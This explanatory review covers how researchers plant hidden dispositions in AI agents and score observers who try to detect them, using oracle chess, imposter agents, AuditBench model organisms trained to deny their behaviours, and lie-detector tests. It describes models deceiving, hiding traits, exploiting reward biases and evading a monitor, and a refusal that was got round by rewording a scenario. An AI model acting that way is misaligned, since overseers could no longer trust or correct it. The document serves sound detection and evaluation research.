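# Measuring how well observers detect the hidden dispositions of AI agents in games and simulations

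## What is tested, and the parts of a test

An AI agent may have tendencies that its users do not know about, such as favouring one customer over another or giving poor advice when nobody is likely to check. To measure how well observers can detect such tendencies, researchers give an agent a trait, keep it secret from an observer, let the observer watch, question or examine the agent, and compare the observer's conclusion with the actual trait. The observer can be a person, another AI model, a team of auditors or a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity.

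*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simple version. You play chess against another person while an oracle advises you. An oracle here is an AI that can affect the world only by sending and receiving messages, and this one plays far better than you or your opponent. A random draw has made it either friendly, so that it always wants you to win, or "anti-aligned", so that it always wants you to lose. You know the odds of the draw but not the result, and the odds are bad enough that you would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it. You therefore have to work out when to trust the oracle if you want to benefit from it.

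A hostile oracle that suggests obvious blunders gives itself away, so it has to find moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. If it builds trust with too many strong moves first, you may reach a position that you can win without its help. A friendly oracle has trouble earning trust because the best move often looks strange to a weaker player, and a hostile oracle can copy any reassurance the friendly one offers.

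Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when a player can tell a friendly oracle from a hostile one. There are many doors, with a great prize behind one, a small prize behind another and nothing behind the rest. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. Provided friendliness is not too unlikely, a friendly oracle names the great prize at once. The player opens that door and now knows the oracle is friendly, because a hostile one would never give up the great prize just to be believed about the small one. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the two types reveal themselves by acting differently. The result changes if one door hides a trap that goes off only when opened second and does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle then gains by giving the great prize away, because the player will trust its second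 suggestion and open the door with the trap. If both types give the same first advice (a pooling equilibrium), the player learns nothing from it, and even a perfect reasoner knows only the original odds that the oracle is friendly. Detection therefore depends on what the agent stands to gain by hiding, as well as on the observer's skill.

The 2020 paper reported no games. It proposed using machine learning to train the oracles, the player they advise and the opponent, and measuring how low the chance of a friendly oracle had to fall before the trained player stopped listening. A player who stopped listening whenever that chance fell below 40% would be a worse result than one who stopped only below 20%.

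### The parts of a test

The chess game has the parts that every such test needs. The *planted trait* is the disposition that the experimenters give the agent, by instruction, payoff or training, and hide from the observer; here it is loyalty or hostility to the player. The *environment* must give the agent opportunities to act on the trait. Miller and colleagues point out that if a player can easily check every suggestion, a hostile oracle can do little more than waste time, which leaves not much to detect. The *observer* is the person or system that infers the disposition, with access that the experimenters state in advance. The observer makes a *report*, such as "hostile, 70% sure", and the experimenters *score* it against the *ground truth*, which is the agent's actual disposition. In this game, a draw determined that disposition before the first move.

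The player's moves cannot replace a report of whether the player thinks the oracle is friendly, because a sensible player may obey an oracle that is very probably an enemy. Suppose one of ten doors hides a prize, and the oracle is friendly with a probability of 15%. Obeying it wins 15% of the time, while guessing wins 10%.

*Deception Chess* describes an amateur trial from November 2023 in which a player beat a chess program with the help of three human advisers, one honest and two lying. Asked afterwards who had been honest, the player gave a 70% probability to one of the liars. By the player's account, the strategy had been to judge the moves rather than the advisers. A single game, against a program that played worse than the advisers had expected, is weak evidence of how often people succeed. But the game's result and the player's answer about the advisers were separate scores, and only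 the answer measures detection.

Two experiments from 2026 use very different versions of the same parts. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) also used chess, but had four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discuss and vote on each move. One copy had secret instructions to argue for a weak move. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used no game and instead trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Their observer is an investigator agent, a model that autonomously questions and tests another model.

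| | Miller and colleagues | Le Mercier and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trait | Friendly or hostile to the player | Arguing for weak moves, by instruction | An unwanted behaviour, by training |
| Environment | A chess game with an adviser | A group discussion of each chess move | Conversations that the observer sets up |
| Observer | The player | A model outside the discussion | An investigator agent |
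| Access | Suggested moves, perhaps with reasons | The agents' messages | Chat, plus one further tool at a time |
| Report | Whether to trust the advice | Which agent is the imposter | Ten guesses at the behaviour |
| Ground truth | The random draw | The secret assignment | The behaviour trained in |

### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest philosophical analysis, that a thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Packing material can mask this disposition, since a well-packed glass would not break if struck, though most people would still call it fragile. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it mimics fragility if someone within earshot hates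 the sound it makes when struck and tears it up whenever they hear it. Philosophers still argue over whether such cases defeat the analysis. In a test, they can lead observers to miss a masked disposition or report a mimicked one that the agent does not have.

A single act is weak evidence of an agent's disposition. At move 21 of the *Deception Chess* game, the honest adviser backed a queen move that was a mistake. One of the liars made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, hoping to steer the player to a weaker move. The worry turned out to be correct, and the lie saved the player from what could have been a losing blunder. Anyone judging the advisers on that move alone would have confused the honest adviser with the liar.

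A disposition also differs from a capability. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it informally: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity, their word for a disposition, is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the difference into mathematics. In a standard model of test-taking, a subject with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

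P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Success is now likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and A scales the peak probability of success to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a reckless agent and a timid one both choose badly, even if both can calculate the averages.

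When tasks vary in difficulty, a bad choice could come from low ability or from a hidden disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore wrote questions easy enough that ability would not affect the answers. Le Mercier and colleagues instead used a weak but honest chess player as a control. Four honest agents finished their games with a median advantage of 198 centipawns, or about two pawns. Replacing one of them with the weak player lowered the median to 91, but the difference was not statistically significant with 20 games per condition. The median was −116 with an imposter and −284.5 with a more practised one, so the damage came mostly from deceit rather than bad chess. The agents themselves were poor at telling weak play from deceit, and when warned that an imposter might be present, they accused the weak honest player.

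Roles are harder to separate from dispositions. In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, where a secret minority works against the majority, a model lies because the rules assign it a deceptive role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such lying always involves any intent to deceive. In one of their examples, taken from a published honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. On prompts from the same benchmark, the model almost always dropped the role when a follow-up message told it to stop roleplaying.

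The persona a model is told to play can affect its behaviour more than the choice of model does. *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark of value alignment, crossed five models with five instructed personas and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the model for 21%. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which analysed dozens of models on questionnaires and behavioural tasks, is more sceptical that models have dispositions of their own, and attributes their apparent profiles largely to how they are measured.

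A test of detection does not need to establish why an agent acts as it does. Researchers can score an observer against an instruction that fixes how the agent will act for the length of a game. The definition of a disposition does not require a motive either. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. They think this is probably a trained reflex and not an attempt to make Alice believe anything, but it is still a disposition that an observer can find or miss. Observers who can spot instructed roles or reflexes may still miss an agent that deceives for reasons of its own.

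### Why ordinary use cannot supply the answer

Millions of people form opinions about AI systems through everyday use, but nobody has a record of the systems' true dispositions to check those opinions against. If a user trusts an assistant that is quietly steering purchases towards one seller, and the user never finds out, the failure goes unrecorded. Artificial tests are needed because researchers cannot compute an error rate without counting such failures.

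Smith and colleagues argue that a deception detector can only be evaluated on examples that researchers can label with confidence, and that apparent deception "in the wild" is often at least as hard to label as the artificial kind. They describe a model trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. Even people who know how the training worked cannot tell from this behaviour alone whether the model was concealing something or had picked up a habit of phrasing. Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by planting a trait in the model, provided they check that the model really acquired it.

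### Two tasks that are easy to confuse with this one

In the Turing test, an observer tries to tell a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time. Participants picked GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. Machines can also be the judges, as in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), where GPT-4 and GPT-5 served as interrogators alongside nearly four thousand people. These tests don't directly measure how well observers detect dispositions. In the chess game, the player knows that the adviser is a machine, and the machine tries to fake benevolence, as Miller and colleagues note.

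Judging whether a single statement is true is also a different task. A model may say something false because its training data ends before the event in question. The labelling instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tell the monitoring model that "a false statement is not automatically deceptive", and to withhold the label when an innocent explanation is just as plausible. A hostile adviser can also do a lot of harm by choosing which true statements to make, and fact-checking those statements would find nothing wrong.

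### What the observer gets to see

A score means little unless we know what the observer had access to. At the narrowest, the observer sees only the agent's actions, such as moves, purchases or votes. Conversation adds the agent's own words. In the chess proposal, the oracle could send just a move, several moves or moves with reasons. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how much the length of the message would matter and how much it would help to let the player ask questions.

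Free questioning gives the observer much more scope than reading a transcript, because the observer chooses the situations. The investigator in AuditBench can write the model's standing instructions, hold long conversations with it, and force it to begin a reply with particular words. It can also have the model write the *user's* next message, which may reveal something that training has taught the model to hide when it speaks as the assistant.

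An observer may also get to read the training data, which can nearly give away the answer. Half of the AuditBench models, for example, learned their behaviour from documents that described it. Finally, an observer may have access to internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers, might in principle detect an agent whose outward behaviour shows nothing wrong. Researchers call tests that use activations "white-box" and tests that rely on inputs and outputs "black-box".

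The agent being tested can also observe its detectors. In Le Mercier and colleagues' chess group, the imposter took part in the discussion where the other agents voiced their suspicions, so it could read why they doubted it. A detector outside the group revealed only its decision.

Researchers use these tests to answer three questions. The first is how accurate observers are with a given form of access, compared with guessing. The second is how easily an agent can mislead them when it has reason to, as the hostile oracle does. The third is whether results carry over from games and specially trained models to agents whose traits nobody planted. Miller and colleagues hoped to approach the third question by varying the game, the gap in skill and the odds of a friendly oracle, and seeing which strategies worked across all the variations. They also worried that developers who had outwitted a chess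 oracle might conclude they could handle something much more powerful.

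## Planting a trait and checking that it is there

Experimenters have to check that an agent has the trait they tried to give it before they score observers' judgements of it. If they tell an agent to be hostile and it doesn't comply, they will mark an observer who correctly reports that it is harmless as wrong. Experimenters plant traits in three main ways: they tell the agent how to behave, they set payoffs or rewards that favour the behaviour, or they train the behaviour into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

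### Telling the agent how to behave

Experimenters can write an instruction in minutes, and they know its exact wording and which agent received it, but they don't know whether the agent will act on it.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, checked this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The researchers asked a language model to write a complete strategy with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, rather than choose move by move. They converted each strategy into a computer program and ran the programs against each other for 1,000 rounds a match. They could therefore inspect a strategy and measure its behaviour before using it in further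 experiments.

The aggressive strategies defected more on average, but Willis and colleagues could not guarantee that each one was aggressive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which academics could hide findings from a colleague. Willis and colleagues solved this by changing the academics to commercial engineers.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with four newer models, each of which wrote 25 strategies per attitude. The table gives the percentage of moves on which the strategies cooperated against each opponent.

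| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative | Neutral against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2 | 8.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3 | 62.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 88.3 |

Strategies labelled "aggressive" clearly behaved differently depending on the model. GPT-5.4 Mini's almost never cooperated with anyone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated with each other on 41% of moves and with cooperative strategies on 63%. An observer who watched one of those Gemini matches and reported a fairly cooperative player would be describing it accurately, but would be marked wrong if the instruction were used as the answer. The 41% is also an average, so it could come from 25 strategies that each cooperate some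 of the time or from a mixture of some that rarely cooperate and some that usually do. It would be safer to score observers against each strategy's measured behaviour than against its label.

For three of the four models, the neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. An observer would have almost no evidence for telling the two apart, so a poor score would point to a flaw in the test rather than in the observer.

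Other games give similar results. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested personas in Ludo, a race game in which players can capture each other's pieces. The model Haiku became more aggressive when told to "play safely". When it had to choose between a capture and a safe move, it captured 88% of the time, up from 66% without a persona. The instruction to be greedy had the strongest effects, probably because it named a concrete goal, advancing towards home, while the others described a style.

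In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 20 personas each and had them play a game with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above. Five personas were trusting and altruistic, and another five were self-interested, including a charming man who always looks for profit. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3:3b, still cooperated in every round of most sessions.

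A persona may change what a model writes about itself without changing its moves. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, had models set priorities for a conquest game similar to Risk, such as how readily to attack a stronger neighbour. When they asked a model for the priorities directly, these varied little from persona to persona. The priorities fitted the personas much better when the model first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a fixed formula converted its answers into priorities. Instead of giving instructions, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) pushed a model's internal activations in a direction associated with altruism. This changed how much money the model shared, but its words and its strategy did not always change together. Experimenters should therefore check for the trait in whatever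 the observer will watch, whether that is the model's words or its moves.

### Setting payoffs and rewards

Experimenters who know the payoffs know for certain what an agent stands to gain, but not what it will do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but over many rounds cooperating can earn more. All the strategies in the table faced the same payoffs, and their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Experimenters who know only the payoffs can therefore label an agent as having had a reason to betray its partner, but not as disposed to do so.

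It can also be unclear whether a reward caused the behaviour. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with example questions with false answers. The models became more likely to answer the next question falsely than truthfully. This was enough for the experiment, but the models could have been either pursuing the reward or copying the examples.

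Similarly, when experimenters use rewards during training, they know which outputs earned the reward but not what the model learned in order to produce them. Smith and colleagues think the loan-application model described earlier more likely learned a habit of phrasing than deliberate concealment, because its training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take a proper investigation.

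Researchers can check for a planted trait by looking for it where training never rewarded it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) regard a model built by Marks and colleagues in 2025 as one of the better-verified cases because it showed its trait in this way. The model learned to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training, and it also exploited biases that its own training had left out.

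### Training the trait in: AuditBench

Training can make a trait persist after the instruction is removed. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted trait in order to study it. AuditBench contains 56 of them, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling the behaviour, and two ways of then training the model not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaves normally with everyone else. Another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

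Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. In their first method, *transcript distillation*, they instructed a version of Claude to play PRISM-4 and show the behaviour they wanted to plant. They recorded 3,000 of these conversations, including some borderline situations in which the behaviour should not appear. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise behave normally, and trained Llama to produce the assistant's side of all 6,000.

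The other method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour rather than examples of it. For each behaviour, a model wrote 40,000 documents about an invented world in which researchers had evaluated PRISM-4 and found that it behaved this way. After training on these documents, Llama showed the behaviour when told that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an automated interrogator extract admissions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrite them into replies that concealed the behaviour. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the AuditBench models learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, or KTO, they also received the original admissions as examples of what not to write. Both methods included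 demonstrations of the behaviour so that the models would keep it while learning to hide it.

Sheshadri and colleagues then checked the behaviour and the secrecy separately. For the behaviour, they put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, had another model grade the responses, and counted how many reached the middle of the scale. All 56 models showed their behaviour more than untrained Llama did. For secrecy, they used 50 prompts that the models had not seen in training and counted how often a model named its own behaviour. In the first release, in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported these confession rates:

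| How they instilled the behaviour | Before training against confession | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript distillation | about 9% | about 1% |
| Synthetic documents | about 51% | about 2% |

Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviour. That seems more convincing for the 9% than for the 51%. The models in the second row had read thousands of descriptions of PRISM-4's behaviour and may have just repeated them. The others had seen only examples of the behaviour, but a few could still describe it.

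The check of behaviour also has a gap, because all 50 scenarios were ones in which the behaviour *should* appear. A model that praised everybody's work could therefore pass the test for favouring Anthropic researchers. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends measuring two rates: r, the share of cases with the trigger in which the model shows the trait, and r_c, the share of otherwise identical cases without the trigger in which it still does. A conditional trait needs a high r and a low r_c. One of the paper's own models leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. The trigger is the patient's sex, so the paper compares the model's answers with and without that detail.

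Training can also plant unintended behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues reviewed 11,060 of the investigator agent's transcripts, they found that some models continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, and 2,235 of the 2,240 cases came from KTO models. The cause was that about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. An observer could have used the original fault to identify KTO models without learning anything about the planted behaviour.

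### Why harmless comparison models are needed

If every agent in a test has a planted trait, an observer who always reports one will never be wrong about its presence. The investigator in AuditBench knows that there is a behaviour to find, so its success rate does not measure how often it would accuse a harmless model. The Llama model also has quirks of its own before any trait is planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them, so an investigator might find a real problem and get no credit for it.

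Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show that a test without controls can mislead. They trained five models to misbehave only when a standing instruction indicated that nobody would review their replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained a harmless partner for each model, and the partner for this one always gave the warning. They tried ten ways of drawing out the bad behaviour, such as writing the first words of the model's reply for it, and collected 100 responses from every model with each method. The harmless models produced the bad behaviour about as often as the others. Without these controls, a tester could easily have mistaken the bad responses for evidence of a hidden trait.

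The models did differ, though. Kane and colleagues gave both members of each pair a little further training on overt examples of the bad behaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model that already had the trait picked up the behaviour faster. So the trait was present, and the ten behavioural tests had missed it. The drawback of this method is that the tester has to guess the behaviour, at least roughly, to write the examples.

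The choice of comparison model also matters, because an untrained model differs from a model organism in everything the training changed, and the trait may be the least obvious change. Wang and colleagues describe two models that showed the same planted trait about 71% of the time, one of which had started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. An observer could identify that one as abnormal without knowing what its trait was. In contrast, some models trained to answer a question with only "yes" or "no" could no longer explain their decisions, which made their hidden rule harder to find.

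Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to check three things: whether the model has the trait, whether it is as capable as before, and whether its output still looks natural. To test naturalness, they ask another model to tell the modified model's written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. A success rate near 50% means it can't tell them apart. All eleven earlier projects they looked at had reported how often the trait appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

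They also suggest a partial remedy, which is to average the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the trained one, W₁:

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁.

The trait is at full strength at q = 1 and gone at q = 0. An intermediate value may give developers a model that keeps most of the trait with less of the damage. Because the training method affects how easy a trait is to detect, developers may also need to plant the same trait in several ways, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) did with three harmless quirks.

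### When the label depends on what the model believes

These checks can establish that a model behaves in a certain way under certain conditions, but labelling that behaviour strategic deception requires more. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argue that we can't yet test a detector for it because we lack examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and a test would need both kinds.

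Their argument starts from how we explain behaviour. If we know what an agent wants and believes, we can often predict what it will do, and if we know what it wants and see what it does, we can often work out what it believes. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Because we know roughly what dogs want, we can investigate, for instance by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is plainly sceptical. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Its apparent beliefs also change with the prompt, and a model that only converses takes no actions we could check its words against.

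Smith and colleagues found cases where a model that appears to be lying may not be trying to deceive anyone. When they told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be labelling a sincere mistake. In another case, the user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter, which looks like deception, but then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. It probably would not have explained this if it had been trying to fool the user.

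A model can make a false statement because its role calls for it, without having a lasting trait of deceiving people. Von Klinski and colleagues assigned models roles that included a staunch flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. The flat-earther role, for example, calls for the false statement that the Earth is flat. To see what the model says outside the role, they asked each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. The false answers therefore came from the role and not from ignorance, and they are no evidence that the model would go on deceiving people once the instruction was removed.

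Von Klinski and colleagues count such answers as lies because the user gets the same wrong information whatever the reason. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether these answers should count. Either choice is defensible, but a detector that ignores role-play will score badly under one definition and well under the other, so testers have to state which they use. AuditBench makes role-play even harder to distinguish from lying, since its training puts the behaviour into a character, PRISM-4, and the testers tell the model that it is PRISM-4.

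Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions, as von Klinski and colleagues do. They would still have to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction. They could instead rely on the model's written reasoning, which is clear evidence when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But they would then label every case of unspoken deception as honest, and could not tell whether a detector was responding to deception or only to talk about it. Studying agents that take real actions would help, since an action can contradict a statement, but it also introduces more rival explanations for what the agent did. Researchers could also hope that detectors built on simple examples will work on strategic deception, but they cannot confirm this without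 the examples that are missing.

Researchers could also train a known belief into the model. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this at first, but they point to work by Slocum and colleagues (2025) in which training on synthetic documents sometimes failed to implant the belief, especially when it was implausible. Training a model to hide a belief also removes the easiest evidence that the model holds it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender.

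Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, combined this with written reasoning. They built 13 model organisms that reason openly about a secret and then deny it in the reply. One kind believes that the user is a woman. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine form but denies knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues discarded responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and tested some of the models on unfamiliar questions where the belief mattered indirectly. The gender models acted on the belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% of the time on the newer Qwen 3.6. Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100%, because many of the questions can be answered without it. By comparison, a model that Cywiński and colleagues trained in 2025 to treat the user as a woman assumed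 a man 23% of the time.

This is probably the best evidence of belief available for openly released models, but it has a circularity that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenters must detect a lie to prove that the model is lying, so their collection can contain only lies that some method can catch. They chose the lies by reading the model's reasoning. A detector that also read the reasoning did much better than three that did not, and they attribute part of its lead to this selection.

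How much checking a planted trait needs depends on what the observer has to report. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly released model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For AuditBench, the developers had checked the behaviour but not the belief. That is enough to score an investigator who reports that a model invents citations about AI safety, because the report is only about behaviour. Scoring a lie detector on the same model's denial also requires evidence that the model knows the denial is false, which nobody has produced.

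## Scoring what an observer infers

Suppose two of the ten players in a game of Mafia secretly belong to the mafia. An observer who calls all ten innocent is 80% accurate but catches neither mafia member. To interpret that accuracy, we need to know how well someone would have done by guessing and which mistakes the observer made.

### Accuracy and chance level

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct, and the *chance level* is the score expected from random guessing under the rules of the test. An observer who must name the two mafia members among ten players can choose from 45 pairs, so a random guess names the exact pair 2.2% of the time. Seventeen of those pairs contain at least one mafia member, so a random guess finds at least one 38% of the time. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) uses both measures for a model that read Mafia transcripts. A score of 50%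 would be more than twenty times chance for naming the exact pair, but only about 1.3 times chance for finding at least one member.

The chance level also changes during a game. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games, calculates it for each vote as the share of the voter's permitted targets who are hidden opponents. In its version of Werewolf, the chance level averages about 40% and shifts as players leave.

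An observer's score also depends on what it knows from the start. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) scored how many players' exact roles a program could identify in six-player games of Avalon. Random guessing gets 33% right from the viewpoint of an ordinary good player, who knows only one role for certain, and 58% from that of the Assassin, an evil player who also knows the other evil player. Averaging over such viewpoints can overstate observers' skill. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), the agents' top suspect was a real werewolf 68.6% of the time, but the paper warns that this figure includes guesses by the werewolves, who know their teammates.

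### Hits and false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, missing a hostile agent and accusing a harmless one. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of hostile agents that the observer flags, and the *false-positive rate*, F, is the share of harmless agents flagged.

Imagine a suspicious observer who flags 84% of hostile agents and 50% of harmless ones, and a trusting observer who flags 50% and 16%. The *sensitivity index*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), shows whether one of them is better at telling the agents apart:

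d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the model behind the formula, every agent seems suspicious to some degree, and the observer flags those above a threshold. Hostile agents seem more suspicious on average, by d′ standard deviations. Both observers have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally able but have set different thresholds. An observer who guesses has a d′ of 0.

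The formula assumes that an observer's impressions of hostile and harmless agents follow normal curves of equal width. It also gives no finite value when the observer catches every hostile agent or accuses no harmless one, which happens often in small tests.

Many detectors give each agent a suspicion score and leave the threshold to the tester. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random hostile agent gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

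AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋).

Suppose an observer gives three hostile agents scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a hostile agent with a harmless one, and the hostile agent has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all of them would leave the AUROC unchanged.

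A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. A detector that catches 60% of hostile agents and flags 2% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.3 and, under the normal-curve assumption, an AUROC of about 0.95. If its users can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless agents, they have to raise the threshold, and the detector then catches 22% of the hostile ones. Testers therefore often report the hit rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which they should choose before they see the results.

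### How rare the trait is

None of these measures gives the probability that a flagged agent is really hostile. That also depends on the base rate, b, the share of agents that have the trait:

P(hostile | flagged) = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

If the same detector, with its 60% hit rate and 2% false-positive rate, examines 1,000 agents, half of them hostile, it raises 300 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 97% of its alarms are right. If it examines 100,000 agents, only 100 of them hostile, with the same hit and false-positive rates, it correctly flags 60 hostile agents but also flags 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are right.

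The stricter threshold would raise the share of correct alarms from 3% to about 18%, but it would miss 78 of the 100 hostile agents. Whether either threshold is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. Narrowing 100,000 agents down to about 2,000 could be very helpful if a second check takes little effort, but useless if every alarm shuts down a service. Planted traits are far more common in a typical experiment than anyone would expect in ordinary use, so the share of correct alarms in an experiment is not a good estimate of the share in ordinary use.

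### Scoring stated confidence

An observer that gives a probability tells us more than one that gives only a verdict. If the observer is *calibrated*, about 70% of the agents it calls "70% likely to be hostile" are hostile. Testers check this by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Confidence can be informative without being calibrated. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), models flagged players as deceptive and gave their confidence in each flag. Flags made with about 50–70% confidence were right only about 24–39% of the time. These figures show considerable overconfidence, although the paper describes the models as tracking the diagonal of perfect calibration in that range. More confident flags were more often right, so the percentages help with ranking suspects but would mislead a user who took them literally.

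Calibration is also not enough. If 10% of agents are hostile, an observer who gives every agent a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any of them apart. The *Brier score* and the *logarithmic score* reward both calibration and the ability to distinguish agents. For N agents, let pᵢ be the stated probability that agent i is hostile, and let yᵢ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Then

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

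Log = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Lower is better for both. The table shows the penalty for a single answer.

| Stated probability of "hostile" | Brier, if hostile | Brier, if harmless | Log, if hostile | Log, if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

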